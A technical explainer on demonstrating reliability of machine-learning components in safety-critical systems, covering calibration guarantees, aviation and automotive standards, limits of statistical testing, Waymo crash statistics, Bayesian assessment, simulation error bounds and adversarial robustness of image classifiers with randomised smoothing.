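0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 55% = 95.05%

The 95% guarantee is true, yet the monitor gets a distance that is too long in almost half of foggy encounters. In 10,000 encounters, there are 45 errors in clear weather and 450 in fog. A pedestrian in fog faces ninety times the risk of one in clear weather, which the overall figure does not show. A guarantee for each individual scene would be better still, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021), by Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, showed that no method can give a useful one without further assumptions about the data.

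The proof also assumed that the new encounter and the calibration data were exchangeable, which means that putting the encounters in a different order would not change the probability of observing them. Independent draws from one operational profile are exchangeable. Frames from ten recorded drives are usually not exchangeable with a frame from an eleventh, because frames from one drive share the same street, light and camera. A developer who counts 10,000 such frames as 10,000 calibration cases may effectively have only about ten. Exchangeability also fails if the developer calibrates in summer and the car drives in winter, if pedestrians learn that the cars stop and start crossing differently, or if somebody designs an image to cause the network to make an error.

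Once conditions shift, the 95% guarantee no longer holds. If fog becomes as common as clear weather, the share of safe distances drops to about 77%, although the network is no worse in either kind of weather than before. The guaranteed rate falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. In this example the probability of fog rises by 40 percentage points, so the guarantee falls from 95% to 55%. This bound is valid but too low to be of much use, and in practice nobody knows the size of a shift in advance.

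The developer can recover part of the lost guarantee by calibrating separately for each kind of weather, computing one q from clear encounters and another from foggy ones. The car then applies whichever q fits the weather. Each kind of weather has its own 95% guarantee, which holds however common fog becomes. In fog, q might be 12 metres instead of 1.8, so the car would have to drive more slowly.

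Group-wise guarantees take more data. A limit of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 calibration encounters in fog alone, and a developer who collects encounters at random would need about 100,000 to get that many. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as fog, darkness and a wet road, make 1,024 combinations, which together need over ten million encounters. The car must also recognise which group it is in. A guarantee for fog is still an average over all fog, so it can hide poor performance in very dense fog or with people in grey coats. EASA suggests that developers look for such cases by studying where in the operating conditions the largest errors cluster, then restrict the system's use or change its design.

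### The numerical targets

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It sets separate targets for functions that rarely act and for those that act often or continuously.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent demands or continuous operation) |
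|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. A reactor shutdown function that is needed once a year and fails on 1 demand in 10,000 has about one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

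Reading the wrong column can make a detector look far more reliable than it is. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per pedestrian appears to meet SIL 3, but a city car encounters pedestrians many times a day, so the hourly column applies. At ten encounters an hour, the detector fails on average once per 1,000 hours. If every miss counts as a dangerous failure, that rate is a hundred times the limit for SIL 1, the least demanding level. To reach SIL 3, the detector would have to miss fewer than one pedestrian in 100 million.

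Aviation regulators limit how often a failure may occur according to its worst effect. The limit for a catastrophic failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people aboard, is one per billion flight hours. This number comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate among them. The limit of one per billion therefore applies to each kind of failure, such as the loss of all flight controls, rather than to the aircraft as a whole.

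### Why aviation software has no failure probability

Engineers can often show that hardware meets such limits because similar parts have failed at known rates. Software does not wear out. Its faults are present at release, and an input that triggers one produces the same wrong answer whenever it occurs in the same circumstances. A program still has a failure probability, which depends on how often each input occurs in use (its operational profile), but the aviation industry saw no trustworthy way to establish a rate as low as one failure per billion hours.

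DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets objectives for the development process rather than a probability of software failure. The number of objectives depends on how serious a failure would be.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
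| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 |

The objectives include writing requirements, tracing every part of the code back to them and testing against them. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Meeting all 71 objectives doesn't justify claiming that the software fails less than once per billion hours. The standard warns against using a software level as a failure rate, so although the second and third columns of the table belong side by side, neither follows from the other. (Zhao lists both DO-178C and IEC 61508 among the standards that set reliability measures and risk thresholds, but of the two, only IEC 61508 does.) Under IEC 61508, engineers similarly calculate failure rates for random hardware faults, but for software they follow development techniques that depend on the SIL.

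These objectives provide much less assurance when the software is a neural network. The code that runs a network is mostly loops that multiply and add, so a few tests can execute all of it. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no engineer can trace a single weight to a requirement. A network could pass every test of its code and still fail to recognise a runway in the rain. Certifiers therefore need another kind of evidence for learned components.

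### What aviation certifiers accept

EASA's concept paper sets process objectives for how developers collect data, train the network and install it. If the aircraft's safety assessment needs a probability, the developers' performance measures must also provide a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure occurs. This requires a probabilistic guarantee, although EASA acknowledges that connecting probabilities from machine learning with safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

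The paper also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap, G, is the difference between a network's error rate on its training data and its error rate in use. A bound has the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap that the developer will accept, and δ is the chance of having drawn a training set for which the promise is false. One classic bound depends on the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. With N training examples,

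G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Large networks have a large d. If d is one million and δ is 5%, training on ten million images guarantees only that the error rate in use is within 55 percentage points of the training error. Training on a billion images reduces the gap to about 9 points. Even a network with no training errors could then be wrong about 9% of the time, so the guarantee doesn't help an engineer who needs an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

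EASA reached the same conclusion in a 2020 study of design assurance for neural networks, published with the Swiss company Daedalean. For large models, such bounds are often too loose unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. The concept paper suggests using a large separate test set in the meantime, because the resulting bound does not depend on the model's size. In effect, this replaces learning theory with statistical testing. EASA also reminds developers that these errors are averages over all inputs, so a good bound can hide a region where the model performs badly, as with the foggy encounters. EASA and Daedalean continued their work on design assurance in a second study until May 2021. A later two-year project for the agency, described in EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement, looked for practical ways to show compliance. One of its tasks was to look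 for EASA's "quantifiable guarantees" of generalisation.

EASA has also investigated worst-case methods. In 2023 it published a study with Collins Aerospace that applied formal verification to a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. A verifier can prove, for example, that small errors in the sensor readings never change the estimate by more than a set amount. Such a proof can help show that a network meets the concept paper's requirement that its output remain stable under expected disturbances throughout its operating conditions. But EASA also accepts test cases as evidence of stability, so developers do not have to provide a worst-case proof.

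The concept paper's most important limit is on where developers may use machine learning. EASA will initially accept no learned component that contains anything at Level A or B, and it limits networks that learn without labelled examples to Level D. It cites little operating experience and the lack, as yet, of an agreed way to satisfy some of the hardest objectives. For now, it also excludes networks that continue to learn in service. A designer who wants AI in a more critical function has to put the critical part in conventional equipment. Regulators have thus moved some way towards those who would prove the safeguards and leave the AI unproven, but they don't require a complete proof of either.

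None of this is binding law yet. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly to apply the EU AI Act's requirements to aviation. In comments published in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency confirmed that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out learning during operation. Developers may update a model offline through a controlled process and must monitor it in service. A second proposal will connect these specifications to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and to systems that operate with a remote human or none. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) said it wants evidence that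 a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain", but it set no general failure probability for AI.

The industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324 (also known as ARP6983), is not finished either. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International, an American one, are developing it jointly. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but in December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting information, worked examples and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require are due in mid-2027. Like DO-178C, the draft provides guidance on development and assurance, so compliance will show that a developer followed a suitable process, but it will not by itself provide a worst-case proof or a probability of failure.

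The United States has similar gaps. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report from a three-year government research project, finds that it is still uncertain how to certify machine learning with confidence.

### Cars and the EU AI Act

Of the three standards relevant to carmakers, ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software. It assumes that the car's specified behavior is already safe and calls for developers to fix every error they find. Werling and colleagues consider this approach unsuitable for perception, where further testing will always reveal another missed pedestrian. ISO 21448 covers such performance limits and allows a numerical target for the whole vehicle. For self-driving cars, it suggests dividing that target among the components but gives only vague guidance on how.

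ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It focuses on data, training and tools, and requires developers to show that the AI component meets its safety requirements, which can include error rates. The standard therefore allows a probabilistic guarantee but sets no universal figure. According to Werling and colleagues, it also assumes that somebody has already turned the vehicle's risk target into requirements for the AI component. They say the existing standards do not explain how to do this for a car whose driver isn't watching the road. To fill this gap, BMW's framework measures the uncertainty in each component and simulates how the errors combine, which gives a probabilistic estimate of the whole car's risk. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the data and on the assumptions about which errors occur together.

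The EU AI Act requires less precise evidence. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, using backups if necessary, and take measures against attacks such as adversarial examples. The article does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a proof covering every permitted input or an upper bound on the probability of failure at a stated confidence.

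The article does not yet apply. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Aircraft and cars come under the Act only indirectly, through their own safety laws, which is why EASA is writing separate specifications. A power company could meet the duty to declare accuracy with a figure such as "99.9% on our test set", but an engineer would still need the operational profile, the bound and the confidence level before using that figure in a safety calculation.

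## Whether very small failure probabilities can be demonstrated

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. Suppose a supplier wants to show by testing alone, at 95% confidence, that a flight-control system meets it. With hours in place of demands, the formula for failure-free tests gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 3 billion hours

A single system running continuously would take about 342,000 years to accumulate the required 3 billion failure-free hours, and a thousand copies would take 342 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century, but it would be carrying passengers before the test was complete. A test plan that allows one failure would require about 4.7 billion hours.

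### The case against testing alone

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this calculation. They used a requirement ten times as strict, at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

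Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults testers have found and fixed, do not provide a practical shortcut. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over five fixes. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Building several versions of the program does not help either, because nobody can assume they fail independently.

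Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under one standard way of representing such ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without one, and about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. A developer's good record adds only limited confidence. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, similar reasoning gives a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will not be reliable enough. Fixing a fault can also introduce a worse one, so testers who want confidence in the repaired system need another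 long run without failures.

Littlewood and Strigini did not think the aviation target unreasonable. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

The argument does not apply to every system. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough for their target. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot save time by supplying inputs faster than they arrive in use. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

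Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the smallest failure probability that can be demonstrated depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, though later writers often credit them with one. They also objected when others used their argument to defend certifying software without any failure probability. A calculation may show little reason for confidence in a system before it enters service, and they considered this a benefit of using probabilities rather than a defect.

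### What driverless miles have shown

Cars have a less demanding target, because people crash far more often than airliners do. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. Their formula is the one for failure-free tests, with miles as the trials:

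n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving all day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years without killing anyone to show that their death rate is below the human rate. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles for human drivers, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is below the human rate.

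The American operator Waymo has now driven nearly as far as the RAND calculation requires. Its published safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. These percentages and the published differences imply approximate counts of 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious ones, where they would have had 58.

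This is strong evidence about injuries. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles support a rate at least 86% below the human rate at 95% confidence, if the human rate is exact and the crashes are independent. The human rate is an estimate, but only an enormous error in it would reverse the result. The comparison provides little evidence about other kinds of driving, since it excludes motorways and, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out, the cars use only roads mapped in advance.

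The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show how many of the three crashes were fatal. The mileage needed to demonstrate a death rate below RAND's human rate depends heavily on that number. The table treats each fatal crash as one death. Waymo's figures also exclude any crash for which it could not obtain a police report in time.

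| Fatal crashes | Miles needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

The 271.3 million miles fall just short of the distance required, even with no fatal crashes. In June, Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles up to the end of March, so the fleet is adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would pass 435 million in spring 2027, but would need more than 40 years to reach the 8.8 billion required for a precise estimate. RAND's benchmark is also only a rough comparison for city taxis, because it covers all American roads and includes motorcycles and large lorries.

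These calculations assume that the system stays the same over all the miles driven. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in a mailing-list discussion, considers RAND's conclusion right but notes that it depends on this assumption and on an unchanging pattern of driving. In July 2026, however, Waymo was adapting the sixth generation of its driving system to a new car model and preparing to operate without a human driver in four more cities.

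Suppose a company makes a major software change every quarter and counts only the miles driven since the latest one. Fifty million miles without a death would show only that the rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate. To count earlier miles, the company has to show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Most updates probably make the cars safer, but tests before a release could easily miss a fault that kills somebody once in 100 million miles.

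### Conservative Bayesian inference

Besides a system's test record, engineers usually know how its developers built it, what reviewers found and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and then gives more weight to the rates that fit the results.

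Few people can justify a complete prior, and at very low failure rates the prior largely determines the answer. Littlewood and Strigini gave an example in which a 1,000-hour test supports a median time to failure of a million hours only if the assessor already more or less believed that figure.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior distribution. The method then finds the prior least favourable to the claim among all those consistent with these beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early paper on this approach.

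Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system's probability of failure on demand is no more than 1 in 100,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it is no more than 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst value allowed for a good system. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as possible. After n demands without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

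0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − b)ⁿ],  with ε = 0.00001 and b = 0.0001

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 demands, compared with 29,956 for the ordinary test, but the 95% here is a degree of belief rather than a confidence level.

The saving also depends on starting with 90% confidence. An assessor who starts with 50% needs about 32,700 demands, which is more than the ordinary test requires. Modest prior confidence does not make the aviation target feasible to demonstrate either. An assessor who is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one per ten billion hours still needs about 830 million hours without failure, or 95,000 years on one system, to be 95% sure that the rate is at most one per billion hours.

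A justified belief that the software has no faults at all is much more useful. If an assessor is 90% sure of this, there is at least a 90% chance that software faults will cause no failure over the fleet's life, however long it is. The remaining risk of at most 10% matches the one in ten risk that Littlewood and Strigini calculated for 1,000 aircraft. Such a belief may be reasonable for a small program with a checked proof, but not for a neural network that recognises pedestrians.

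### When one failure is too many

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how failures during testing change the number of demands a test needs. In one of their examples, the assessor wants to be about 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46 demands. A standard prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely requires 4,602 demands without a failure. The conservative version keeps only that prior's probabilities for three ranges: up to 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. It requires 46,861. If one demand fails, the total rises to 9,229 with the standard prior and 52,320 with the conservative version.

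In some cases, no number of later successes is enough. Suppose the upper boundary of the middle range is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior then places the lowest range's probability on perfect software, which a single failure rules out, and all the remaining probability at 1 in 1,000 or higher. Even after an endless run of successes, the assessor can conclude only that the failure probability is 1 in 1,000. This gives a 95.5% chance of handling 46 demands without failure, so the assessor can never reach 99%. In this example, any boundary above about 1 in 4,600 has the same effect.

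The result means that the assessor's stated beliefs were too vague to support the claim after a failure. It does not mean that one failure makes software untrustworthy, because no sensible engineer holds such a prior. An assessor with evidence for a narrower range could still regain confidence in the claim. Restarting the count after a repair would only appear to solve the problem. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing.

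*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), by the same two researchers, examines the quality of the records. Its example is a self-driving car's runtime monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not in which way. The missing detail makes no difference if there have been no failures, but after one failure it can make a supposedly cautious assessment far too optimistic.

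Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the assessor's log omits the type of mistake, the assessor needs about 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the log includes the type, and the assessor can justify a tiny minimum probability for each type, a conservative assessment requires about 10 trillion more, or roughly 32,000 years of driving for one car at ten decisions a second. Without those minimums, no number of correct decisions is enough, because the assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that never makes that type of mistake, and the failure rules out such a monitor.

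The numbers are illustrative. In practice, operators should log the type of every failure, and assessors who lack this information should repeat the calculation for each possible mix of types and use the lowest result.

Correlated outcomes cause another problem. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about whether successive decisions are independent, the assessor's guaranteed confidence rose at first as the failure-free record grew, but then fell towards zero. A very long run without failures might mean only that the car stayed in easy conditions.

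### Simulation and its errors

Developers of self-driving cars need not rely on road testing alone. Werling and colleagues call testing the finished car only on the road an "approval trap". They test components separately and combine the results in simulation. In their three-sensor example, this cut the data needed by a factor of 100, provided that the sensors fail independently. Simulated cars can also drive billions of miles without endangering anyone, and multi-level splitting can estimate a one-in-a-million failure probability from thousands of samples instead of millions.

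These methods reduce the sampling error, but the simulator may still be wrong. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini suggested treating a doubtful assumption cautiously, by supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. For a simulator, this means the system's failure probability is at most the probability that the simulator is wrong plus the failure probability if it is right.

Call a real scenario well modelled if the simulator gives the right outcome for it and generates it at least 1/c times as often as it occurs on the road. Let δ be the probability that a real scenario is not well modelled. Then

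p(real) ≤ c × p(simulated) + δ

Here p(simulated) is an upper bound on the failure probability in the simulator, at a stated confidence level. The factor c covers events that the simulator produces too rarely, and δ covers events that it omits or gets wrong.

Suppose the target is one failure in a billion scenarios. Rare-event sampling suggests a simulated failure probability of 1 in 100 billion, and the simulator makes some dangerous scenarios ten times too rare. Allowing for that error raises the figure to 1 in 10 billion, which is still within the target. But if the simulator also models one real scenario in a million badly, the bound must allow for failure in all of those scenarios. The bound is then slightly over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the target, and running more simulations cannot lower it.

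To show by random checks that δ is below one in a billion, the developer would have to compare the simulator with about three billion real scenarios and find no mismatch. Testing the system directly would require the same number of scenarios.

The bound is pessimistic, since a car will cope with many situations that its simulator gets wrong. A developer could try to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these situations, which would reduce the second term to one in a billion. By the usual formula, this takes 2,995 such situations without a failure. If they occur once in a million scenarios, collecting them takes about three billion scenarios. Engineers can shorten this by recreating the situations on a test track, but only for situations they already know the simulator gets wrong.

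A simulator for a self-driving car must run the same software as the car. Its images must lead the neural network to make the same mistakes as real images do, including mistakes caused by glare or a dirty lens. Simulated pedestrians and drivers must react to the car as real people would, and dangerous combinations of events must not be much rarer in the simulator than on the road. Replaying recorded drives is a good check on the images but a weaker one on the reactions, because once the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recording no longer shows what other people would have done. Rare-event sampling makes these requirements harder to check, since it concentrates on unusual near-crashes, for which developers have the fewest recordings.

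Simulation is more convincing when a system's inputs are simple. The software that shuts down a reactor receives a limited set of sensor readings, which a test computer can reproduce exactly. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very long tests of this kind feasible. They warned that doubt then remains about the test equipment and the oracle, the program or person that decides whether each answer was right. If the oracle and the software are based on the same misunderstanding of the plant, the tests will not reveal the mistake.

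Designers can also set a lower reliability target for the software. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, a level that testing can support. A plant that needed a lower risk had to have separate protection as well.

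## Reliability under random noise and under deliberate attack

All the test plans for very small failure probabilities assume that nobody chooses the demands to make the system fail. If somebody does, a good record under random conditions may be very weak evidence of reliability. For example, Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network withstood nearly all random noise but failed almost completely under attack. Much of this gap is due to geometry.

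### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, one for each answer. A change to the image causes an error if it moves the point across a boundary into a wrong region. Suppose the boundary near the image is flat.

Gaussian noise of size s adds an independent random number, typically about as large as s, to each of the 3,072 values. By Pythagoras's theorem, the whole noise vector has a length of about

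s × √3,072 ≈ 55s

Only the part of the vector that points straight at the wall can carry the image across. That part is a single random number of size s, and the rest of the vector runs parallel to the wall. If the wall is at distance r, the share μ of noisy images that land on the wrong side satisfies

r = s · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An attacker can move the input directly toward the boundary, so they need to move it only a distance r.

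| Errors under noise | Distance to the boundary | Typical noise length divided by smallest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33s | 24 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75s | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00s | 9 |

Reducing a network's error rate under noise from 1% to one in a billion moves the decision boundary only from 2.33s to 6s away from the image, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. An attacker could still make the network err with a change one-ninth as long as the noise it routinely withstands.

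Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through the case of s = 0.1, with colour values between 0 and 1. At a 1% error rate, the boundary is 0.23 away, while typical noise has length 5.54. An attack spread evenly over the image changes each value by about one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, while the noise typically changes it by about 25. In three dimensions the same noise would have a length of only 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary, so the effect depends on having many dimensions. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the length of typical noise is 167 times the distance to the boundary at a 1% error rate.

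### Where the flat picture fails

Real classifiers have curved decision boundaries, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that slight curvature makes little difference. In d dimensions, an image has to move about √d times as far in a random direction as in the worst direction before the classifier's answer changes, with high probability and up to constant factors. They also showed that an attacker who is limited to m randomly chosen directions, but can combine them in the most harmful way, needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest possible attack. If m is 1% of d, the change is only ten times as long, which may still be invisible in a large photograph.

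On four image classifiers, with m between 1% and 25% of d, the measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. The proof requires very flat boundaries. When m is 1% of d, the radius of curvature must be more than 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues found curvature too hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundaries instead. These were nearly straight, except where two boundaries met.

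Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on individual images. For each image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the nearest error they found was at about the distance the formula predicted.

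They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which makes no assumption about the boundary's shape. If a network errs on a share μ of noisy images, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy images lie within s · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. A flat boundary achieves this limit. The five networks they examined were already close to it, so errors can be moved much further from noisy images only by reducing the error rate under noise.

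The theorem covers noisy images but not the clean image they came from. A network that errs only on images more than 57s from the clean one, in any direction, fails on about 1% of noisy copies, as in the flat case, but an attacker who starts from the clean image has to cover 57s instead of 2.33s. Conversely, a thin spike of errors can reach almost to the clean image and still contain almost none of the noisy copies. In one of Ford and colleagues' examples, the network labeled a panda a "miniature poodle" in 1 out of 1,000 noisy copies. In the flat case, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

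Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around the image. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε, the chance that one random change crosses it is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of dimensions. For n = 3,072 and a ball ten times as wide as the smallest attack, that is about 1 in 10 million. Under mild assumptions about the data, they proved that a classifier can be accurate, open to a small attack on almost every input and almost immune to random noise, all at once.

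They then attacked real networks. Whenever an attack on an image succeeded, they also tried 2,000 random changes to that image, up to five or ten times as large as the attack. For the three smaller datasets, each network distinguished two classes, and the figures are medians over pairs of classes.

| Test images | Attack succeeds | Any of 2,000 random changes succeeds, up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
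|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.07% | not measured | 1.4% |

The two noise columns count only images on which the attack had succeeded. Noise was much less dangerous than the attack, as the theory predicts, but much more dangerous than a flat boundary allows. By the formula, 2,000 random changes, each ten times as long as the attack's change, should succeed on at most 1 CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they succeeded on two in five. Perhaps the boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack, a simple one that follows the network's gradient, may have missed the nearest errors. If the true distance were half of what the attack found, the limit for a single random change would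 rise to about 1 in 100, and 2,000 attempts would easily be enough to find an error. The flat-boundary model explains well why there is a gap between noise and the attack, but an engineer can't use it to calculate the size of that gap for a particular network.

The studies disagree about whether training on noisy images protects against attacks. Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit, while Sutton and colleagues found almost none, along with a large loss of accuracy. Both favour adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. This can improve resistance to attacks without improving reliability under noise, as it did for one digit-reading network tested against small attacks.

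### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turned the flat-boundary formula into a guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They build a smoothed classifier g from any network f. To classify an image, g adds independent Gaussian noise to each of many copies, runs f on them and returns the most common answer.

Suppose that f gives a certain answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives that answer for every change to the image shorter than

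R = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

The proof looks for the network that would make g easiest to attack. When an attacker shifts the image by a distance L, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Of all the networks that give the answer on a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses most from the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to it. For that network, the share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/s)

This stays above one half as long as L is less than R, so g's answer doesn't change. Every other network does at least as well. The proof uses no other facts about f, so f can have any size or design, whereas bound propagation has to work through the network layer by layer.

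Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it from a sample. If f gives the same answer on all of 100,000 noisy copies, then by the reasoning behind failure-free tests, p is at least

0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

at 99.9% confidence. With s = 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. In a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker could change every colour value by almost nine steps out of 255 without leaving this radius. In a photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius allows just over one step per value.

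That is the best result possible with 100,000 copies, and f usually labels some of them differently from the rest. Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the best noise level they found for each radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. At the time, no other certified defence worked on ImageNet.

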